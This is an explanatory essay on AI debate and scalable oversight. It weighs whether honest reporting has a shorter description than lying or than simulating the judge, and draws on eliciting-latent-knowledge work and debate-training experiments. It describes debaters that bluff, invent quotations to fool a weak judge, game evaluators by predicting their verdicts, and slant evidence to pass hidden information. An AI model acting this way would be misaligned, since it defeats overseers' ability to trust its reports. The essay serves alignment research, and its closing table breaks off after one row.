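# Whether honest reporting is the simplest policy for an AI debater to learn

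## Debate training and three policies it could produce

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards each debater according to the judge's verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to assess directly.

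*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a company's software. One debater writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns a wrong value, and the writer defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and soon the two disagree only about which version of that library the company runs. The judge can look that up quickly, without understanding the rest of the code.

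A model trained through debate might learn to report what it believes, to argue for falsehoods, or to say whatever the judge is likely to accept. One argument for expecting honesty is that reporting a belief is the simplest of these policies and that training favours simple policies. Assessing that argument requires the details of the game, a clear description of the rival policies, and a measure of simplicity.

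### The debate game

In the version Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads everything and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the two answers might have picked Bali without thinking of the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska without knowing about the faster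 service. The transcript omits nearly everything else relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. It follows a single line of argument, and the judge relies on each debater to have chosen the line most damaging to the other's case. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, stressed in an interview with Daniel Filan that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was playing reasonably and raising the relevant criticisms.

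A single debate therefore proves little. The hope is to train a model on many debates through self-play, in which copies of the model take both sides, so that its opponent improves as fast as it does. Since human judges are slow and expensive, developers can train another model to predict human verdicts and use it to judge most of the debates. After training, they can skip the debate and just ask the debater for the answer.

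Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments must decide where it holds. They hope that, if it holds, two well-trained debaters will both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of debate training at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. Each reasoned privately before writing a response that the others could see. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed during training. It gave eight independent votes on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the remainder, so if Alice won six votes,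 she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Truth could therefore affect a debater's reward only through its effect on the judge, which leaves room for policies other than honesty.

### Chosen sides and assigned sides

Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues point out that their debaters choose what to argue for, so both may defend the same answer. In a courtroom or a debating society, somebody has to take the weaker side. Irving and colleagues avoided this requirement because they did not want to train a model explicitly for deception.

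Experiments often assign the sides anyway, as the 2018 paper did. In its one machine-learning test, two debaters saw a handwritten digit that the judge could not see, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The researchers made one debater honest and the other a liar. With six revealed pixels, the judge reached the right answer on 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The reasoning is that if an honest player beats every liar, a debater who can choose sides and plays well enough will choose honesty. Kenton and colleagues note that later studies by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues, which trained language models to debate, assigned each debater to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

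The argument that honesty is simpler because it does without the machinery for building persuasive falsehoods can only apply to games in which debaters choose their sides. If sides are assigned and a model must defend a wrong answer in half of its debates, it needs that machinery whatever else it learns, and a policy of stating its beliefs would break the rules of the game.

The design of Kenton and colleagues falls in between. Alice picks her own answer, while Bob is always the critic. The researchers tried instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions and, in another prompt, to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Under either prompt, Bob earned whatever share of the votes Alice lost, so confirming a correct solution reduced his reward. The case for honesty is therefore stronger for Alice's answer than for Bob's critique. Letting debaters choose their side may also affect who wins.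 *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title, based on debates about subjective questions with no answer key.

### From ideal players to trained ones

Much of the theory of debate concerns ideal players. Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. The proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano came to think that real debaters would fall well short of this. In their trials with human debaters on physics questions, a dishonest player could often construct an obfuscated argument, which is long and contains a fatal flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. The honest player knows that the conclusion is false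 but cannot show the judge where the argument goes wrong. Barnes told Filan that the team's experiments had not firmly established this, though she was pessimistic about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who offer a protocol that limits the problem under certain conditions, observe that obfuscation arose naturally in those trials and that play may tend to settle on it. If honest play does not always win, a proof about the best possible strategy does not establish what a model will do after training, which depends on the strategies that training tends to produce.

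### Three policies and one bridge

A policy here is the rule a trained model uses to turn a question and a transcript into its next statement. A debater's world model is the part of the debater that represents what is going on and what will happen. Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the debater's world model represents a flaw in the design that will make the bridge collapse.

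An honest reporter states what its world model contains, so it answers that the bridge is unsafe and names the flaw. A deliberate liar has the same belief but builds a persuasive case that the bridge is safe. A judge simulator predicts the judge's reaction to each possible answer and gives the one it expects the judge to accept.

The results of these policies depend on what the judge can verify. In one version of the example, the flaw is an overloaded cable, which anyone can confirm from the table of loads. In the other, the deck sways in a steady crosswind, which shows up only in a long simulation that the judge cannot follow, even when an opponent points out the flaw.

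| Policy | Overloaded cable (the judge could spot it) | Swaying in crosswind (the judge could not) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | Unsafe: a cable carries more than its rating | Unsafe: a steady wind will shake the deck apart |
| Judge simulator | Unsafe: a cable carries more than its rating | Safe: every load is within its rating |
| Deliberate liar | Safe: the rating includes a generous margin | Safe: every load is within its rating |

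In the overloaded cable case, the honest reporter and the judge simulator give the same answer and win, while the liar loses. The first two can't be distinguished by their transcripts or rewards. In the crosswind case, their answers differ, and the simulator gives the same answer as the liar, but for a different reason. The liar states the opposite of what it believes about the bridge. The simulator uses its knowledge of the bridge only to predict the judge, so it would just as readily condemn a sound bridge that looked flimsy.

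The honest reporter and the judge simulator, which agree on easy questions and differ on hard ones, come from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report things it knows and its developers do not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, call the honest reporter a "direct translator" and the judge simulator a "human simulator", and introduce them with a thought experiment about a vault whose cameras can be fooled. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls the first the "intended policy" and the second the "instrumental policy". "Instrumental policy" is slightly broader than "human simulator" because it covers any policy that games the training objective, whether or not that objective is a human's opinion.

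*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the bridge. Developers train a model to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's judgment. Both policies score perfectly until the model is given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

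The same authors distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer given the model's beliefs. An honest reporter with mistaken beliefs about steel will therefore give false answers about bridges and still count as honest. The simplicity argument concerns honesty in this sense, so it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are correct.

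### Description length and the simplicity prior

To say that one policy is simpler than another requires a measure. The usual choice is description length, the number of bits needed to specify the policy in a fixed language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the idea with two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of nines, and the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" specifies it completely in about 25 characters. The other is random, and its shortest complete description is the number itself. Formally, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer U output x:

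K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A conditional version, K(x|y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. This measure is more useful for a debater because all three policies belong to a model that already has a world model, so we only need to compare the extra bits each policy requires. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the goals a model might acquire in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, arguing that the model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so only the added complexity of using them matters.

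The simplicity prior turns lengths into probabilities. A policy of L bits gets weight 2<sup>−L</sup>, which is the chance that L tosses of a fair coin would spell out its program. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) attributes this weighting to Ray Solomonoff, who used it as a universal starting point for prediction. If one policy takes L₁ bits and another takes L₂, the odds in favour of the first are

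2<sup>−L₁</sup> / 2<sup>−L₂</sup> = 2<sup>L₂ − L₁</sup>

The odds between two policies depend only on the difference in their lengths in bits. Suppose honest reporting takes 200 bits beyond the world model and a rival policy takes 210 (both figures are invented). The odds are then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of honest reporting, and they would be the same at 5,000 bits against 5,010. A one-bit advantage gives odds of only 2 to 1, while a 20-bit advantage gives about a million to 1. Training examples on which both policies do equally well do not change these odds.

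Ten bits is barely more than one character in an ordinary text file, so a gap that small may depend on the choice of programming language. Switching from one reasonable language to another can change a description length by up to the size of a translator between the two. Theorists usually ignore this because the limit is the same for every object. Carlsmith doubts that it can always be ignored, and the doubt seems right for small gaps, since a translator of a few hundred bits is more than enough to reverse a ranking based on a ten-bit difference.

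It is also unclear which language to use for a neural network, since nobody writes one as a program. Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity. One is how long the code would be if the network's algorithm were rewritten in a language such as Python. The other is how many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, the algorithm takes up. The second measure is vaguer but closer to something that training has to use sparingly.

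### Running time and inductive bias

Description length leaves out how long a program takes to run, so the simplicity prior does not penalize slow programs. "Try every combination of wind, traffic and temperature until the bridge fails" is a short instruction that could keep a computer busy for years. Carlsmith's full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes simplicity from speed because a simpler algorithm frees parameters, while a faster one frees computation. The simpler of two algorithms can be the slower one. For models that behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, Carlsmith thinks the loss of speed generally outweighs the gain in simplicity.

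Inductive bias is a training process's preference among policies that score equally well on the training data. Any learner needs such a preference. For example, infinitely many curves fit a row of dots that lie roughly on a line, so a learner that draws a straight line is applying a bias that doesn't come from the dots. The simplicity prior is one hypothesis about the bias of neural network training, and a penalty on running time would be another.

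Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training strategy is indifferent between models that perform equally well, it may produce the judge simulator rather than the honest reporter, even when the evaluator errs only on questions outside training. An argument for honesty therefore has to show that training favours the honest reporter. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* considers the possibility that training instead has a strong inductive bias towards "predict human answers", and looks for changes to the learning process that would remove it.

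## The case that honest reporting has the shortest description

The simplicity argument is based on listing the parts that an honest reporter and a deliberate liar each need and comparing the totals. In the argument's strongest form, the liar needs every part the honest reporter needs, plus an extra one.

### What a liar has to add

Both policies need a world model, W. A debater whose world model doesn't cover bridges will lose debates about them to one whose model does, so rewarding wins should produce a good world model whatever the debater then says. Both also need an output map, T, which turns W into statements the judge can follow. For example, W might represent an overloaded cable as stresses at thousands of points, and T would turn this into "a cable carries more than its rating".

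The honest reporter consists of W and T alone. Christiano and colleagues offer a version of this idea as a reason for hope in their vault example. A model that predicts what the cameras will show must already understand what is happening in the room, so the most natural way for it to answer questions "may be" to translate that understanding into human language.

A deliberate liar needs W because it has to know the truth in order to avoid it, and T because its falsehoods also have to reach the judge in words. It then needs a further part, F, to produce the falsehoods. F must pick one false claim from the many available and fit it to whatever the judge can check. If the table of loads is public, for instance, the liar can't misquote it and has to explain it away, perhaps by inventing a safety margin. F must also foresee the opponent's reply, because a claim that collapses at the first objection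 is worth little. The lengths in bits are

L(honest reporter) = |W| + |T|

L(deliberate liar) = |W| + |T| + |F|

where the length of each part assumes that the earlier parts are available. W and T cancel out, so under the simplicity prior the odds favour the honest reporter by 2<sup>|F|</sup> to 1. If F took only 30 bits, about four characters of ordinary text, the odds would be about a billion to one, and a working generator of persuasive falsehoods looks much longer than that.

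Some dishonest policies have shorter descriptions than honest reporting. "Always answer 'safe'", for example, needs neither W nor F, but it loses to any opponent who can point to an overloaded cable. Inductive bias only chooses between policies that win equally often, so honest reporting should be compared with a liar that wins as often as it does, and F has to be long enough to make that liar possible.

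### Shorter, faster, easier to find, easier to win with

Claims that honesty is easier than lying, such as OpenAI's statement that the truth is easier than an elaborate lie, can mean that honesty is shorter to describe, faster to compute, easier for training to find or easier to win with. Counting W, T and F gives direct evidence only about description length, and the other claims can be false even if the count is right. For example, a policy can be short to describe but hard to find, just as the code to a six-digit safe takes about 20 bits to write down but can take a million tries to guess.

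Honest reporting isn't always faster than lying. A liar that runs W, T and F does more computing than an honest reporter that runs only W and T, but a debater can also bluff. It can call the bridge safe because "every load is within its rating" without simulating crosswinds, whereas the honest answer requires that simulation, so the bluff may be faster. Refuting a lie can also take more computing than telling it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write that under certain stability assumptions, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets honest debaters win with computing resources comparable to those of dishonest opponents. This result doesn't show that honesty takes less computing than lying, and it depends on a purpose-built protocol.

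Paul Christiano reported in 2021, after seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, that a large fraction of optimists expected some strategy to make sufficiently smart models report their beliefs instead of gaming the training objective. This is a prediction about how models generalise, and it could be right even if nobody can measure the description length of honest reporting. Christiano was less confident and looked for cases where it would fail.

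In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski began by assuming that every bad argument has a defeater, meaning an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. That isn't enough if good arguments also have convincing false rebuttals, because the judge then can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one. Rohin Shah suggested assuming that convincing dishonest replies do not always exist. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that they are harder to find during training, even if they always exist.

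How much harder lying must be than telling the truth depends on the scoring. In Demski's version of the game, a debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal and its target loses two. Suppose a debater notices a lie, can refute it with probability p, and expects a successful dishonest reply with probability q. Speaking up then gains p − 2q on average, while conceding gains nothing further. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the debater expects to gain 0.2 points by exposing the lie. If q rises to 0.4, it expects to lose 0.2 and does better by conceding. Demski concludes that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and that a general guarantee would need this to hold even between the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation. This calculation concerns search rather than description length, so honesty's advantage may shrink as debaters get better at searching.

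In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that an AI research agent would not sabotage its company's work. They do not assume that training will find honesty on its own, and they make debate training subject to "exploration guarantees", which are assurances about the strategies that training tries.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models arrive at honesty more easily than deception. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as whether to accept praise for a teammate's analysis when correcting the manager would mean losing a raise. They then disturbed the answers by rewording the dilemma, sampling again or adding noise to the model's internal activations. Deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones much more often than the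 reverse, and the researchers infer that honesty occupies a larger region of the model's internal space. Some of this asymmetry is expected, since the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning, and a disturbance tends to turn a rare answer into a common one. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, so the result describes the defaults from earlier training, which may differ from what debate training would produce.

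Irving and colleagues based debate on the remaining claim, that honesty wins. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested it with four models on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, after checking which view each model consistently held. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the arguments against the debater's own view as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. When debaters could choose a side after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, they tended to take the judge's side, even though arguing from belief helped them win. None of these models had trained on debate for the experiment.

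Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters. In some runs, they prompted Alice to give wrong final answers, but during training her accuracy still peaked at about the same level as with the ordinary prompt. They hypothesise that "the easier route to winning" was to ignore the prompt and solve the problem. Accuracy recovered even when Alice had no opponent, so the judge, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, probably explains much of the recovery.

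### Stating the opposite of a belief

A liar can use a simple F. On a yes-or-no question, it can work out the honest answer and reverse it, which adds about one bit to the description. Cleo Nardo (2023) makes this point about the characters that chatbots play in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Nardo treats a character as a list of traits, each with a number for how strongly the character has or lacks it. Specifying a trait such as deceitfulness takes many bits, but specifying its number takes few, perhaps only one. Once training has specified a character, specifying its opposite therefore takes only "a few extra bits". Nardo adds that for a real language model, the relevant measure is probably the model's own prior over characters, not Kolmogorov complexity.

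Reversal also works in the other direction, since one more bit turns a policy that always states the opposite of what it believes into an honest reporter. Neither policy's description can therefore be much shorter than the other's in any reasonable language, and a one-bit gap is far too small to support any confidence that a debater will learn to be honest.

However, simply reversing the honest answer usually loses. Early in Kenton and colleagues' runs with the misleading prompt, Alice made inexplicable leaps to answers that her own analysis did not support. Sometimes she wrote in her response that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training on the judge's verdicts was enough to stop this, without a preference for short policies. Reversal is also undefined for most questions that are not yes-or-no. "Add one to the correct answer" is a short rule for getting a mathematics problem wrong,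 but the working still has to lead to the wrong number, and a false account of where a bridge will fail has to explain how it would fail there.

The simplicity argument therefore has to rest on persuasive falsehood, and the length of F depends on whom it has to persuade. F must be long if the judge catches most errors. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, the critic Bob came to rely on bluffs. He invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and added bold type and capital letters. A single sentence could describe that strategy. The argument is thus weakest for easily fooled judges, who most need a debater they can trust.

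### The honest debater's model of the judge

So far, the honest reporter has only had to answer questions, but a debater also has to win. In the holiday example, Alice had to realise that a late passport would matter more to the judge than the quality of the beaches, and that Bob might have a reply. To compete well, an honest debater needs a model, J, of what the judge can check, what the judge finds convincing and how the opponent is likely to respond.

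The liar's F also contains J, since fitting a falsehood to the judge's evidence and foreseeing rebuttals both require it. F therefore consists of J and a remainder, R, which picks the falsehood and uses J to defend it. If the honest debater needs J too, the liar's description is only |R| longer. Suppose F takes 300 bits and J accounts for 285 of them (again, invented figures), leaving 15 for R. The odds in favour of honesty fall from 2<sup>300</sup> to 1 to 2<sup>15</sup> to 1, or about 33,000 to 1. If R takes only two bits, they fall to 4 to 1.

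| Training set-up | Honest policy | Deliberate liar | Extra length of the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, with no need to persuade | W + T | W + T + J + R | J + R |
| Debating a side the debater chooses | W + T + J | W + T + J + R | R |
| One network trained to argue assigned sides | W + T + J + R | W + T + J + R | Almost nothing |

The honest debater may manage with a cruder J than the liar. True statements are consistent with one another without any planning, whereas a liar has to check each new claim against everything it has already said and everything the opponent might bring up. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, expect consistency to favour debaters who describe the world accurately, at least where the rules let debaters make broad claims and hold them to those claims later. Under such rules, the liar has to do work that the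 honest debater doesn't, so the gap in description length is wider than |R|.

Assigning sides removes most of what is left of this case, since the network then needs R whatever else it learns. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a single model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting. The judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points after training. Debate can evidently help a judge even when half of the speeches defend a falsehood, so a gain in judge accuracy is no evidence that debaters become honest.

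Letting one player choose its answer does not fully solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose hers, but they used roughly half of each training batch to train the same network to play Bob, her critic. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. The network could then use whatever it had learned about attacking correct solutions when it played Alice. Training a separate network for each role would keep that skill out of the network that plays Alice, but they point out that it would double the memory required.

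### Choosing which truths to tell

"Report what you believe" is also incomplete as a rule for debating. A world model holds far more than a short transcript can, so the debater still has to decide which beliefs to report, in what order, and how to frame them.

A debater's choice of which true statements to make can decide the verdict. Kovařík and Carey study a simple game in which debaters reveal features of the world one at a time and never lie about them. In the bridge example, suppose the design is safe only if all twenty cables are sound, and each debater may make ten statements. All twenty are sound, but the judge initially gives each cable an even chance of being faulty. The debater defending the bridge can confirm that ten cables are sound. Its opponent uses its ten statements to make true remarks about the paint. The judge then puts the chance that the other ten cables are all sound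 at 1 in 1,024 and wrongly concludes that the bridge is almost certainly unsafe.

The example relies on a judge who ignores that debaters may select their evidence, and it would fail if each side had twenty turns. Kovařík and Carey prove that such debates reach the truth when each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature. With even one turn too few, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

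Holland and colleagues show that the choice of evidence matters even when the judge reaches the right verdict. In their bridge example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe, but it also has a hidden aim of suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove its case with accurate evidence while favouring evidence that points to poor maintenance. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about maintenance that nobody debated.

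Holland and colleagues formalize this for a protocol in which one debater reports the probability of each step in a long computation, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report. The first debater nudges every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. They prove that if the nudges are small enough, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of its reference value, while the information it passes on grows with the number of steps. The theorem requires each nudge to be smaller than 1/2,400, so the proof guarantees a substantial amount of information only after something like millions of steps. The formal result is therefore more informative about very long computations than about a debate of a few turns, although the bridge example works without that many steps.

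As a partial fix, they also propose letting the cross-examiner challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. Checking a hundred rounds together can expose a bias about ten times smaller than checking them one by one can, but it gives the judge more work and still misses biases below the new threshold. *Unexploitable search* describes the same problem for AI systems in general: many solutions may be compatible with a reward for honesty, and a misaligned system could exploit the freedom to choose among them. It proposes adding another zero-sum game, designed so that no system exploits this freedom at equilibrium.

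An honest debater therefore needs a selection rule as well as W and T, which adds to its bit count. A short one is "say whichever true thing the judge will find most persuasive", which uses J and permits the remarks about paint. A rule such as "say whatever will give the judge the most accurate picture" is closer to what people want from an honest adviser, but it has to specify what counts as an accurate picture and would probably take more bits. A liar needs a selection rule too, so the extra length may largely cancel out. But a preference for short policies could favour a debater who misleads with true statements over one who informs the judge.

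### How large the advantage over the liar is

An honest debater that chooses its own side still has a shorter description than a deliberate liar, by roughly |R| bits. But odds of 2<sup>|R|</sup> to 1 overstate its advantage, because they compare it with only one particular liar. If R takes 20 bits, each liar gets about a millionth of the honest debater's weight, but about a million 20-bit strings could serve as R. Most would produce nonsense. If one in a thousand produced a liar that won as often as the honest debater, those thousand or so liars would together have about a thousandth of its weight, and the odds would be a thousand to one instead of a million to one. There are also many honest debaters, because they can choose among truths, and this shifts the odds back toward honesty.

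The size of the advantage therefore depends on how rare successful lying is among the possible additions to an honest debater, which in turn depends on the judge and the opponent. None of the experiments described here measures it. The comparison does not apply to a judge simulator, because it never aims to say something false and so does not need R.

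## The case that simulating the judge is as simple

Christiano and colleagues explain the worry about judge simulators with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The owner can watch the vault through a camera, but its many mechanical devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

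A video can look fine when the diamond is gone, because a sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The part of the system that predicts the video, called the predictor, has to represent this tampering to get the video right. Developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, including clumsy tampering that anyone would notice, and hope it will keep answering correctly when people can no longer follow what is happening.

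### Two reporters with the same score

To describe what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who label the reporter's training data both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which ones directly depend on others. Given the values of some variables, it yields probabilities for the rest. The predictor enters the opening video and the planned actions, infers the probable values of everything else, and reads off the closing video. The people's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor's might have a separate variable for whatever occupies each point in space.

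An honest reporter translates from the predictor's net into the human one. It looks through the points for the diamond, sets the diamond's location variable in the human net to match, and answers from that variable. A judge simulator takes only the videos and the list of actions from the predictor. It then uses the human net to infer what a person who saw those videos would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

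If a robber plainly covers the lens, both reporters mention the tampering. Every training question is this easy, so the two give the same answers in training and earn the same score. They differ when tampering leaves no trace that a person would recognise. The predictor's net still represents the theft, and the honest reporter reports it. The simulator answers from the video, which shows the diamond on its pedestal, so it says the diamond is safe. Questioning the simulator therefore doesn't protect the owner against a plan that fools the camera.

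Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter it would find. They reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, so their SmartVault example shows that training could produce a simulator but not how likely this is. Christiano still put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

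### Harder questions and better simulators

An obvious remedy is to train on questions that a simulator would get wrong. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. Unlike an honest reporter, one that simulates the observer gets this question wrong.

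Training could instead produce a simulator of a more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulator matches the honest reporter on all the new questions too, but it still fails if the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Christiano and colleagues consider debate as one way to improve the labels further, since AI assistance could help people understand more of what the predictor understands. They assume for the sake of argument that the assistance works as intended, and still conclude that it isn't enough, because it requires too many resources. Gradient descent may need fewer resources to give a predictor some kinds of knowledge than AI assistants would need to explain that knowledge to people. With limited resources, even well-assisted people would then know less than the predictor, and a reporter could simulate those people.

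*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* points out that this objection is about computing requirements and identifies no flaw in the debate game itself. It suggests using debate to choose the vault's actions, rather than only to train a reporter for a system trained another way. The judge would then hear arguments about a plan before the vault carries it out. But the debaters would still be trained on the judge's verdicts. Wherever those verdicts are right, a debater that predicts them can do as well as one that reports its beliefs.

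### Pointing at what gets written down

The simulator in the SmartVault example carries its own copy of human reasoning, which could make it longer than the honest reporter. In 2021, Christiano gave a reason to expect the simulator to be much shorter. A model that is good enough at predicting the world must also be good at predicting people, including those who label its training data. The simulator can therefore reuse what the model has already learned about human reasoning.

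Suppose a model sees several days of video and has to say whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People who watch the later footage supply the correct answers for training. An honest reporter and a simulator of the judge would both use the same world model to work out what Alice will do. The simulator then only has to pick out one more fact from that model, the answer that will go into the training set. The honest reporter needs rules that connect "Alice", "train" and "home" to whatever the world model uses to represent them, and similar rules for everything else people might ask about. Much of a language is arbitrary, so these rules are hard to compress, and the honest reporter has more to learn than the simulator.

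The shortcut matters when the labellers would be wrong. If someone is going to blackmail Alice in secret, the world model may predict the blackmail and also predict that the labellers will miss it. The simulator will then answer as if there were no blackmail.

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger, who worked on this problem with Christiano, makes the comparison more precise by describing two programs. Both build a world model from the input and deduce statements from it. They differ only in the last step. The honest program translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer among the deduced statements, and translates it back into words. The other program finds a deduced statement about how a human would reply to the question, and outputs that reply. It can treat the question as a string of characters because the human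 inside the world model interprets it.

Christiano illustrated the argument with a world model of a trillion bits, an honest final step of 10,000 bits and a simulating final step of 1,000 bits. The totals are

L(honest reporter) = 1,000,000,000,000 + 10,000 bits

L(judge simulator) = 1,000,000,000,000 + 1,000 bits

The world model cancels out when the two totals are compared, leaving a gap of 9,000 bits. That gap is less than one part in a hundred million of either total, but it gives the simulator prior odds of 2<sup>9000</sup> to 1.

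Christiano made up these figures to illustrate the argument, so they show how much a gap would matter but are not evidence that one exists. As ordinary text, 1,000 bits is about 125 characters, enough for a sentence saying whose answers to look up. 10,000 bits is about 1,250 characters, or some 200 words, which seems very short for a guide to the whole of English. The real gap could be much larger if the honest reporter has to build that guide from scratch, or zero or even negative if the world model supplies most of it. If the honest step took 950 bits, the odds would be 2<sup>50</sup> to 1 in favour of honesty.

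### How much the honest reporter can reuse

Hubinger points out that a world model that includes people must contain a lot of information about how they use words, and that an honest reporter could reuse it. Hubinger thinks this reuse would "very plausibly" make up for all of the honest reporter's extra bits.

In Christiano's example, reuse would have to save 9,000 of the honest reporter's 10,000 bits to make the two policies equally simple. If it saved 8,990, the simulator would still be favored 1,024 to 1. Even saving all 9,000 would only produce a tie, so developers would need another reason to expect honesty. Christiano has proposed changes to training that might help offset the honest reporter's extra bits and then give it an advantage.

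Hubinger also describes two cases in which reuse might fail. In one, the world model represents people at the level of individual neurons, so it can predict what they will say but contains no convenient list of what their words mean. In the other, the world model contains a usable account of how people get from evidence to answers, including their biases, because it has to predict their mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that account would be to copy the mistakes as well, so the supposedly honest reporter would give the same answers as the simulator.

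The simulator might be shorter even if the model has no other need to predict people. Christiano considers this possibility in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, where an AI system and a person divide the world up differently. The person may think of trees as a basic category, for example, while the AI system classifies plants in some other way. Given a question q and observations ω, the two policies can be written as

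honest answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

simulated answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Here P′(s′ | ω) is the AI system's belief about the state of the world, in its own terms, and P(s | ω) is what the person would believe after the same observations. The function "Answer" turns a belief in human terms into words. The honest policy needs c, a correspondence that converts the AI system's states into human ones. The simulator does not need c, but it needs the human world model behind P.

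Suppose the camera shows a cat. The correspondence c maps a room with a real cat to "there is a cat", and it maps a hacked camera to "the camera has been hacked". The simulator's output depends on the video, so if the hack is good enough, it outputs "there is a cat" in both situations.

Which policy is shorter depends on whether c takes more bits than the human world model, and Christiano suspects that it often does. People may have arrived at their world model by something like a search for simple explanations of what they see, which would make it relatively short, and there is no similar reason for c to be short. Christiano calls this argument shaky and allows that c may be simple. Still, the argument shows that the worry doesn't depend entirely on a ready-made model of the labellers.

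### Why the liar comparison misses the simulator

The argument that honesty is simpler than lying relies on F, the part of a deliberate liar that produces persuasive falsehoods. A judge simulator has no such part. If V is the part that picks out the judge's reaction from the world model, then for a model that only answers questions

L(judge simulator) = |W| + |V|

The honest reporter's length is |W| + |T|, so the gap between the two lengths is |T| − |V|, which does not include F. The table below combines Christiano's figures with the invented length of 300 bits for F from earlier.

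| Policy | Parts beyond the world model | Extra bits | Prior odds against the honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | T | 10,000 | Even |
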